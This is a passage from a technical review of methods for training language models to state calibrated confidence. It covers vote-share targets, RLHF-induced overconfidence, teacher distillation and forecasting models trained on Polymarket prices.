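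Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found that vote shares had a similar advantage over majority labels on three datasets. They kept large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Vote shares reduced KL divergence by 32% on a set of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images that included many disputed ones, by 16% on POPQUORN (a set of politeness ratings), and by 13% on ChaosNLI. The average reduction is about 20%, although the abstract reports 32%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two datasets.

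Singh and colleagues' entropy correlation on ChaosNLI was only 0.28, up from 0.13 with majority labels. Kohli's model reached 0.64 on data from the same collection, probably because Kohli fine-tuned the whole model, which had also learned the task beforehand. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their votes are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. Their results show that models can learn this target but can't show that it is correct, because KL divergence and entropy correlation were both measured against the same votes.

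### How many votes, and whose?

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, which is too few to measure disagreement on a single item. Suppose the true split is 60/40. The minority label wins a vote of five people 32% of the time, and all five agree 9% of the time. The vote share has a standard deviation of 0.22 with five votes, compared with 0.05 with 100. Five identical votes are weak evidence that an item is clear, since they occur 33% of the time even when one person in five would disagree.

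Training is more forgiving, because the noise averages out over similar items. Kohli built vote shares from random subsets of ChaosNLI's annotators and measured how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 votes each subset size achieved:

| Votes per item | Share of improvement, KL divergence | Share of improvement, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
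| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the leading label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking items by how much they divide people also requires the shares of the less popular labels, which take more votes to estimate. The pattern was similar on DICES, a dataset in which people judge whether chatbot conversations are safe, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. These figures somewhat overstate how well a few votes work, because Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to choose which version of each model to keep.

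Correcting a finished model takes even fewer votes. Tao and colleagues report that fitting a temperature to one random vote per example worked as well as fitting it to the full vote shares. They were estimating a single constant from the whole dataset, so they didn't need an accurate vote share for any one item. Kohli's experiment leaves open how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more votes on each. As with success rates, if items are plentiful, new ones usually help more than extra votes on old ones.

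More votes can't correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Suppose 20% of younger annotators and 80% of older ones find a message rude. A pool that is 70% younger gives a vote share of 0.38, while an evenly divided pool gives 0.50 for the same message. A model trained on the first pool would output 38% for everyone. Singh and colleagues note that this is a real concern for politeness, because earlier work on POPQUORN found that annotators' demographics influence their ratings. Kohli's test with held-out annotators doesn't address this problem, since the 20 people in each held-out group came from the same pool as the 80 whose votes trained the model.

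### Rewarding a language model for stating the split

The models so far were classifiers, which output a probability for each label directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a language model to write the probabilities as text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reads an item, reasons about it and states a percentage for each label. If p is the vote distribution and q is the stated one, the reward is

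H(p) × [1 − D(q, p)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. H is the entropy of the votes, scaled so that it is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are evenly spread. H is meant to give disputed items more influence on training.

Here are the results on ChaosNLI, where a lower distance means a closer match to the votes:

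| Training | Distance from votes | Accuracy on majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the votes, without H | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Reward for matching the votes, with H | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the votes than before training. Rewarding a match to the votes improved both. The results were weaker on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled with emotions. There, the distance between the model's probabilities and the votes fell from 0.681 to 0.465, and leaving out H gave a slightly better 0.449.

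It is unclear how much H contributes. Wu and colleagues use the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. All responses to an item share the same H, so this division cancels it out, except on items where annotators were almost unanimous. The gain from H on ChaosNLI may therefore come from ignoring those items, or from chance.

A model that matches annotators more closely on average can also still make large errors on individual items. In the example Wu and colleagues use to illustrate the method, annotators gave 45% of their votes to "entailment", 17% to "neither" and 38% to "contradiction". The untrained model gave 100% probability to "contradiction". The trained model's output reflected the disagreement, but it gave 50% to "neither", the label with the fewest votes.

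### Can models predict disagreement without training on votes?

If language models could predict which items people disagree on, developers would not need to collect annotators' votes. Ni and colleagues tested this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label identified disputed items better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, but agreement among a model's own answers is a poor substitute for data on how much people disagree.

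Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers matched the vote shares less closely than conventional chat models did on the most disputed items. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions with chat models built on the same base models, and the reasoning models came closer to the vote shares in only 9 of 50 comparisons on these items. Making them reason for longer didn't reliably help. In a sample of 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models' outputs usually relied on everyone applying the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' outputs covered how people with different backgrounds might react.

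Small models fine-tuned on human votes often predict disagreement between annotators better than much larger models that are only prompted. On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa and at most 0.46 for the prompted models.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with newer models. They sampled 40 answers per comment from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for 2,000 GoEmotions comments. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of the human votes at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Part of the shortfall may come from sampling answers, the method that Ni and colleagues found weaker. The human spread is also noisy, with only three to five annotators per comment,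 but the same noise affects RoBERTa's result. All four prompted models are small, and larger ones may do better, though in Ni and colleagues' tests, size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement.

### Preference ratings reward sounding sure

Preferences between chatbot responses were an exception in Ni and colleagues' tests. The small models learned almost nothing from fine-tuning on human ratings about which comparisons would divide people, with correlations of 0.00 and 0.02, while the best prompted model reached 0.23. Yet ratings of this kind have shaped the confidence of most chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

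In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The chatbot then learns to write responses that score well. The implicit confidence target is whatever level of confidence earns the highest score.

A simple model shows what that confidence might be. Suppose raters notice a fraction d of wrong answers. They like a response more the more confident it is, unless they notice that it is wrong, in which case they dislike it more by the same amount. For an answer with probability p of being right, stating confidence c then changes the expected rating in proportion to

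c × [1 − 2d(1 − p)]

This is linear in c, so the best choice is always either the lowest or the highest confidence. If raters notice half of the errors, the bracket equals p, so full confidence is best for any answer with some chance of being right. If they notice 80%, full confidence is still best whenever p is above 0.375. Even perfect raters would favor full confidence for every answer more likely right than wrong. Like the plain-distance penalty, the rating fails because it isn't a proper scoring rule.

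OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign of the problem. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 before post-training, which included RLHF, and 0.074 afterwards. These figures were based on the probabilities of answer tokens, not confidences written as text, and the report didn't isolate which part of post-training caused the increase.

RLHF can cause overconfidence of this kind even if raters pay no attention to tone. In theory, it multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the first answer becomes about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as likely as the second,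 which turns the raters' 60/40 split into a 98/2 split in the model's answers.

If this sharpening is fairly uniform, it should be easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, had already found that adjusting the temperature largely restored the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to the same amplification of preferences, and they reduce the overconfidence by further fine-tuning. Both methods need questions with known answers.

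Adjusting the temperature can't correct a preference for confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human raters behind preference datasets were biased against responses that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached confidence scores to existing responses to test whether reward models learn such a bias, and found that the models tended to favor high stated confidence whether or not the response was good.

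Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on responses with confidences attached, so that it scores high confidence higher in responses that raters preferred and low confidence higher in those they rejected. The other does not change the reward model but adjusts its scores during training. Stating high confidence then raises the reward for a response that scores above the recent average and lowers it for one that scores below. Both remedies reduced calibration error in Llama and Mistral models and kept performance close to that of models trained with ordinary RLHF.

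These remedies remove the automatic bonus for confidence, but they still use preference as a substitute for correctness. So do systems that replace the human rater with a model judge. If raters prefer a fluent explanation that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 to a clumsy one that gives the correct date, 1869, the retrained reward model learns to favor high confidence in the wrong date.

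## Teacher models and the evidence the student lacks

Developers can also take confidence targets from a teacher, another language model whose confidence the student learns to reproduce. A teacher may have more relevant information than human raters, and it costs much less per answer.

But the right confidence depends on the evidence available. In the Suez Canal example, the teacher has the encyclopedia article and can assign 99% confidence to the date. The student gets the date right in six attempts out of ten, so its confidence should be 60%. If the student copies the teacher's 99%, its excess Brier score is 0.39², or about 0.15.

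Copying a teacher's confidence assumes that the student has the same information as the teacher and that the teacher is calibrated. Developers usually violate the first assumption on purpose by choosing a teacher with more information, because the student would otherwise learn little from it.

### An early argument against imitation

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about answers in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he said that a language model already holds something like a graph of facts from its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it what to do with them. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". This trains a model to state the title if the fact is in its graph and to produce an answer anyway if it isn't, so even correct training answers can teach a model to make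 things up.

Schulman added that training on incorrect answers can have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold information. Imitating the hedges of a less knowledgeable teacher should do the same, because the student would learn to write "I'm not sure" about facts it knows. People writing training examples can't easily avoid either problem, since they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the first problem to recur in small models trained on ChatGPT's output, making them hallucinate more often.

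The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the mechanism more generally. An imitator that can't see what the demonstrator saw has to guess it, and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it. Giving the imitator all of the demonstrator's information would solve the problem in theory, but the post describes this as very impractical.

Schulman's remedy was to fine-tune a model on examples of expressed doubt, to teach it how to say that it is unsure, and to use reinforcement learning to teach it when to say so.

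### When the teacher can see the solution

The clearest later test of this argument comes from on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own attempts instead of on text from another source. *The Illusion of Certainty*, the Salesforce paper that reported an accuracy cost for RLCR, examines versions in which teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The teacher's prompt also contains privileged context, meaning information that the student will lack in use, such as the correct solution. Training repeats four steps:

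1. The student reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. The teacher reads the question, the privileged context and the student's response.
3. At each token of the response, both models assign a probability to every possible next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, which keeps the target steady. The teacher generates no text itself. The update reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which becomes large if the student gives a token high probability and the teacher gives it very low probability.

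The paper tests two existing methods that give the teacher different privileged context. SDFT provides a correct demonstration from the dataset, while SDPO provides feedback on the task or one of the student's own attempts that a verifier has accepted. In both, the update covers the whole response, so the student learns from the teacher how to solve the problem and what number to write after "Confidence:". With the solution in its context, the teacher favors numbers close to 1.

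The teacher may be copying some of that certainty from the demonstration. In the paper's example of an SDFT prompt, the demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The experiments do not separate the effect of copying from the effect of seeing the solution.

### Why helpful context biases the target

Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and let μ_T(x, z) be the chance of a correct answer given the privileged context z as well. Suppose the teacher states μ_T and the student learns from it with squared error. By the conditional-mean result, the student learns the average over contexts, E[μ_T(x, z) | x]. The paper proves that this average equals μ(x) if contexts occur in training as often as they naturally would. In that case, the student would learn its own chance of answering correctly, even though it could not reproduce how the teacher's confidence varies with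 context.

Developers, however, choose contexts because they help. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by one of two methods, which it picks equally often. One works 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the model is right 50% of the time. A teacher that sees an attempt, and so knows which method it used, would state 90% or 10%. Over all attempts, these average 50%. But if developers keep only successful attempts as context, nine out of ten will use the good method, and the average becomes

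0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The student learns to state 82% confidence when it is right half the time. If the teacher's context also showed that every attempt in it was correct, the teacher would state nearly 100%.

The 82% could become correct if the student also learns from these examples to choose the good method nine times out of ten, since it would then be right 82% of the time. The student remains overconfident to the extent that it learns the teacher's confidence faster than the teacher's skill, and a number is much easier to copy than a way of solving problems.

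The methods in the paper don't use squared error, so the average is only a guide to what the student learns. For a single token, the reverse KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher writes either "95%" or "20%", and gives "95%" a probability of 0.98 in half of the contexts and 0.40 in the other half. The ordinary average is 0.69, but the student learns to give "95%" a probability of 0.85, because the reverse KL divergence heavily penalizes putting probability on "20%", which the teacher nearly rules out in half of the contexts.

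### What distillation did to confidence

Before distillation, Qwen3-8B answered 31.0% of a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly, with an average confidence of 0.897. SDFT raised its accuracy to 49.1% and its average confidence to 0.972. On ToolAlpaca, a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6% and average confidence from 0.971 to 0.996.

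The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose in all eight combinations of two models, two tasks and two methods. But accuracy rose more in every case, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, from 59 to 48 percentage points in the chemistry example.

SDFT more clearly damaged the ranking of Qwen3-8B's answers by confidence on the tool task. The paper measures this ranking by the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one has higher confidence. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties. SDFT reduced it from 0.40 to 0.09, probably because nearly every answer now had the same confidence.

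The students stated almost complete confidence in the many answers they still got wrong, which fits Schulman's argument about guessing. But they also learned to solve more problems, so imitation taught them more than how to sound knowledgeable.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The paper's fix, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning but replaces its confidence with the student's success rate. The student attempts each question eight times without the privileged context, and a verifier checks the answers. If six are right, the target is 0.75. CaOPD replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's context with this number, then applies the usual update. The teacher now tends to predict 0.75 where the confidence is stated, and the student learns to do the same. The reasoning comes before the confidence in the text, so the new number barely affects what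 the student learns about solving the problem.

SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so there the repair costs little more than checking them. SDFT needs the eight extra attempts.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the Brier score that the model would get by always stating its average accuracy.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant |
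|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: SDFT | 49.1% | 97% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry: SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry: SDPO | 80.6% | 94% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Chemistry: SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Tools: SDFT | 67.6% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Tools: SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 70% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Tools: SDPO | 66.2% | 97% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
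| Tools: SDPO with CaOPD | 70.9% | 65% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

CaOPD lowered the Brier score every time without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Its confidences also beat the constant with SDPO, but not with SDFT. On chemistry, the SDFT version was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 50%. Its ECE of 0.27 is more than twice that 12-point gap, so it must have been overconfident in some groups of answers and underconfident in others.

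Sampling may explain part of the underconfidence, because the training attempts used a temperature of 1.0, the tests used 0.6, and models often answer more accurately at lower temperatures. Model size may also matter. The paper says the confidence of a repaired 0.6-billion-parameter model, about 0.3, faithfully reflected its limits, but this model was right about 58% of the time. Olmo-3-7B, the other model in the main experiments, was overconfident. After SDPO with CaOPD, its average confidence on chemistry was 87% and its accuracy was 64%.

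In CaOPD, using fewer than eight attempts per question left the student overconfident. CaOPD trains the model to write its confidence as a number. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1, so the student has no examples of the values in between. In EliCal, by contrast, two samples per question worked as well as twenty because the head learns an average.

CaOPD's targets also depend on what the verifier accepts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24. The SDFT and CaOPD models both chose the right tool but filled in an optional Bible version and language, which the answer key left out, so both answers counted as wrong. SDFT's confidence was 1.00 and CaOPD's was 0.10. CaOPD's low confidence predicted the verifier's decision well, but the user might have been satisfied with either result.

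### Unfamiliar tasks

The paper also trained Qwen3-8B on one task and tested it on the other, using SDFT as the base method:

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Chemistry | SDFT | 36.7% | 96% | 0.60 |
| Tools | Chemistry | SDFT with CaOPD | 44.3% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Chemistry | Tools | SDFT | 66.2% | 99% | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | Tools | SDFT with CaOPD | 64.7% | 95% | 0.31 |

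The paper calls this robust generalization on weak evidence. In the transfer from tools to chemistry, CaOPD greatly reduced the ECE but replaced overconfidence with underconfidence, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than SDFT did (0.35 for both). In the transfer from chemistry to tools, the repaired model was about as overconfident as Qwen3-8B before any training, which had the same accuracy (64.7%) and an average confidence of 97%.

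Training on both tasks worked better. A model that learned tools first and then chemistry had an ECE of 0.13 on chemistry, compared with 0.27 for one trained on chemistry alone. Its Brier score of 0.21 was also better than the constant's 0.25. Chemistry was not an unfamiliar task for this model, but the result suggests that varied training data help.

### Larger models as teachers

A teacher may also have more knowledge than its student because it is larger. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5-7B to teach DeBERTa-v3-base, a classifier about one-eightieth its size, to solve algebra word problems with five answer options. The teacher assigned a probability to each option, and the student learned to match both these probabilities and the correct labels. The probability of the top option served as the confidence, rather than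 a number written by either model.

Brown and Russell tried a second teacher, a small network called a probe. They trained it on correct answers to predict the right option from Qwen's internal states.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The overconfident teacher produced an overconfident student, with a gap of 21 points between average confidence and accuracy. The gap for the probe's student was only six points. These results come from one dataset, and neither student's accuracy was far above the 20% expected from guessing. Even a model whose average confidence matches its accuracy may not be calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

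Option probabilities should transfer from teacher to student more safely than a written confidence. A 70% probability that option B is right describes the question, so it means the same whoever answers. If a student can't tell apart two questions for which the teacher gives the highest probability to different options, it learns to divide its probability between those options, and its confidence falls. A "95%" written after an answer describes one answerer's chance of being right. A student trained on many such numbers learns their average, which is still 95% even if the student is right far less often.

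In principle, a student that perfectly learned a calibrated teacher's average option probabilities would be calibrated too, even if it knew much less. Over all the questions that look alike to the student, the teacher's average probability for option B equals how often B is right. For targets of this kind, the teacher's calibration matters more than any gap in knowledge between teacher and student.

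### Does calibrating the teacher help?

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that softening a teacher's probabilities makes its student less overconfident. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with temperature scaling, which leaves the teacher's choice of category unchanged. The part of the expected calibration error that comes from overconfidence fell from 16.9 to 8.5 percentage points in one student and from 11.1 to 2.9 in another. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 and 0.5 points, respectively.

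A calibrated teacher isn't enough to make a student calibrated. The first student was still overconfident by 8.5 points, even though softening had cut its teacher's overconfidence to 1.2. One reason may be that students also trained on the correct labels, which act as targets with 100% confidence. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that this is why slightly underconfident teachers worked well in their tests.

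Those tests also offer evidence on whether an underconfident teacher makes its student underconfident. Softening left the first student's teacher slightly underconfident overall, but underconfidence contributed only about 0.3 points to that student's ECE. The student also learned from labels, which pushed its confidence up, so a student that learned only from an underconfident teacher might do worse.

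In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a more selective correction to small text classifiers. They retrained the teacher to spread its probability on inputs it found hard. When the teacher's top choice was still wrong, they moved some of that probability to the correct label. On a set of banking requests with 77 categories, the student's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three other distillation methods. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was also higher, at 0.92 against 0.83 for ordinary distillation, which suggests that the student was not simply less confident about everything.

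The banking student also tended to give lower confidence to requests from other domains than to familiar ones. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.945 on one outside dataset and 0.968 on another, compared with 0.939 and 0.958 for the best alternative. These improvements are small, and the correction adds little when there are only a few categories.

Neither set of experiments involved a model that writes its confidence as text. Developers who want to use such a model as a teacher can't judge its calibration from its accuracy. On the chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*, GPT-5.4 was right 72.9% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time with an average confidence of nearly 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with accuracy and average confidence both at 83.8%. Even its confidence would be a poor target for a student that gets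 half of the questions right, because the student would learn to state an average confidence of about 84%.

### Teachers that grade the student's answers

A teacher can instead grade the student's answers, and then its extra knowledge helps. With the encyclopedia article, it would mark the student's date for the Suez Canal right in six attempts out of ten. The average grade is 0.6, which is the confidence the student should state. The student doesn't need to know what the teacher knows, as long as the grades cover the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

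*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to answers several sentences long, which can't simply be marked right or wrong as a whole. The student writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A judge model receives the question, the student's sentences and evidence such as Wikipedia pages or search results, and grades how factual each sentence is on the same scale. Dividing both by 10 gives a confidence c and a grade f between 0 and 1.

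One version of the method uses GPT-4o as the judge. It pairs each response carrying the judge's grades with a copy carrying random wrong ones, and trains the student to prefer the first. The other version uses reinforcement learning, with a copy of the student as the judge because calling GPT-4o throughout training would cost too much. The reward for each sentence is a rescaled form of

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

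On average, this is highest when c equals the expected grade, which is not quite the probability of being right. If the judge gives half marks to partly correct sentences, a sentence that is certain to be partly correct has an expected grade of 0.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong. A reader would want to treat these two sentences differently, but the student learns to write 5 after both.

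The method also needs an accurate judge, for the same reason that other methods need an accurate verifier. Evidence seems to matter more than the judge's size. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a frozen copy of the student in the first version, the results were only slightly worse and still beat the strongest sampling method they tested. But where the evidence doesn't settle a claim, a copy of the student may rely on the student's mistaken beliefs and reward confidence in them.

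A variant of CaOPD replaces the verifier with grading by the teacher. The teacher writes a reference answer using the privileged context, and the target is the share of the student's attempts that match it. If all eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the reference is right, the target is 0, whereas sample agreement would give 1. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT, the ECE was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on the tool task, close to the 0.266 and 0.228 obtained with a verifier. But the teacher still had a correct demonstration in its context, so its reference answer was nearly as good as an answer key. For an open-ended question with no supplied solution, the reference would be only the teacher's best attempt.

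## Training forecasters on market prices

Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of about 30%. Developers can use that probability as a confidence target as soon as trading starts, while they may have to wait months to label the question with its outcome.

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded small language models for matching Polymarket prices. Levy argues that a model learns more per question from a price than from an outcome, because the price depends less on chance.

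### One price or one outcome

Levy's example is the question "If I roll a six-sided die, will I roll a 6?" The right forecast is 1/6, or about 17%, but the outcome label is always 0 or 1. On any single roll, a forecast of either 0% or 100% would have scored best, and 17% scores best only on average over many rolls. If the target is 1/6 itself, the right forecast scores best on every roll.

The outcome of a die roll with a 1/6 chance of success has a variance of 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.139. If market prices for similar events miss the true probability by five percentage points in random directions, their variance is 0.0025, so one price estimates the probability about as precisely as the average of 56 outcomes. This advantage holds only if the errors are random.

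To measure how much random outcomes hinder training, Levy used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on them in three ways. In the first, the model's reward depended on how close its answer was to the correct one. In the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a probability and flipped a weighted coin, so a problem with the answer 40 had a target of 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. In the third, the model earned a reward only for correct formatting.

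After 512 problems, the model trained on exact answers got about 75% right, the one trained on coin flips 65%, and the one rewarded only for formatting 67.5%. Repeated runs with coin flips had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the 65% is only one standard deviation below the result for formatting alone. This is weak evidence for Levy's conclusion that the coin flips usually did harm, and a safer conclusion is that training on 512 of them had no measurable effect. The ten-point gap between exact answers and coin flips is more convincing, but it overstates the advantage of real prices, which are only estimates of the probability.

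### Matching 512 prices

For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 yes-or-no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Sonar Reasoning Pro, a model with web access from the company Perplexity, wrote a short news summary for each. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters read the question, its rules and the summary, then stated a probability. If m is the market price and q is the stated probability, the reward is

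m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = m. Levy limited the penalty to 5, since a confident error could otherwise cost an infinite amount. The models saw each market once, and their forecasts for the last 128 served as the test. The table gives the average penalty (cross-entropy), so lower is better, with standard deviations:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
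| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.661 ± 0.023 | 0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.975 ± 0.035 | 0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 ± 0.148 | 0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 ± 0.10 | not trained |

Always stating 50% would score 0.69. The Qwen models started out worse than that and finished closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, though it is a much larger model. But some of the improvement could come from learning what a typical price is. If the average price were 15%, a model that always stated 15% would score 0.42, about the same as the trained 1.5B and 7B models. Levy's table doesn't include this kind of baseline, so it's hard to tell how much the models learned about individual events.

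Larger models did not end up closer to the prices. Levy attributes this to the short summaries limiting all of them equally. Longer summaries helped Claude much more than they helped the small trained models, which suggests that size matters once there is more to read. But Levy ran each size only twice, and the results for the 7B model varied so much that a moderate effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

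Levy also tried training on outcomes. These models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and their questions came from Manifold and Metaculus, two other forecasting sites. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to noise in the outcomes, but the questions and the source of information had changed too.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the training algorithm also weakens the outcome results. The algorithm was standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so distorts learning from chance events. The division distorts training on prices less, because the best forecast for each question is then a fixed number. But it usually pushes forecasts toward 0 or 100%, so it doesn't readily explain why these models got stuck at 50%.

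Levy notes that the price experiment did not separate training and test markets by date, so markets about the same event could fall into both groups. Four of the 512 short summaries also contained the current market price or a number close to it. Levy calculates that these four summaries could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with an actual gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between Claude and the trained models. That calculation spreads the four cases over all 512 markets. If they were all among the last 128, the limit would be 0.16, which is still smaller than the actual gap.

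### What a price teaches

One of the markets was on whether either side would break the ceasefire between Israel and Iran by July 11, 2025. According to the summary, which Perplexity's model generated in October, both countries had kept firing on June 24, the day the ceasefire began, so the market must have resolved to "Yes". The trained model's stated confidence was 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

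Levy chose this example because the summary misstated what had happened. Some readers thought it showed leaked information, since Perplexity's model wrote the summary after the deadline. Levy answers that the summary and the price are from the same time, so traders had access to the same news. They also had a reason to check that news against the market's rules, under which intercepted missiles didn't count.

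The student had no such check. By the conditional-mean result, which also holds for this reward, it earns the highest expected reward by stating the average price of all the markets it cannot tell apart. Suppose that, among markets whose summaries report a "Yes" settlement, the price is near 100% nine times out of ten and near zero otherwise. The student then learns to state about 90% after every such summary, including the wrong ones. Training on prices therefore teaches a model to estimate the crowd's belief about an event as well as its inputs allow.

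A market resembles a teacher with privileged context, but training on its prices doesn't have to make the student overconfident. If traders know everything in the student's inputs, and the price is the true probability given all they know, the student learns the same probability from prices as from outcomes, with less noise. The size of the reduction depends on the student's information. In the die example, nearly all the noise is chance, which prices remove. But prices, like extra samples per question, can't remove the variance between markets that the student can't tell apart, so a student with poor information gains much less from them.

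### Training on outcomes alone

Models can also learn to forecast from outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative squared error against the outcome. They used each question once, in chronological order, because repetition would have let the model memorize the results. On 1,265 later questions, the best version trained this way had a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.215 before training. Adding about 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question lowered the score to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

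Several groups improved on this approach in 2026:

- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. On 293 questions written by people on Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. A version of Qwen3 seven times as large scored 0.211.
- In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a Metaculus scale where 0 means always stating 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Always stating the previous tournament's rate of "yes" outcomes would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only three points instead of seven.
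- Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had GLM-4.5-Air forecast 1,028 events on about four dates each and scored every forecast against the final outcome. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, or to 0.668 with one date per event. (This version adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

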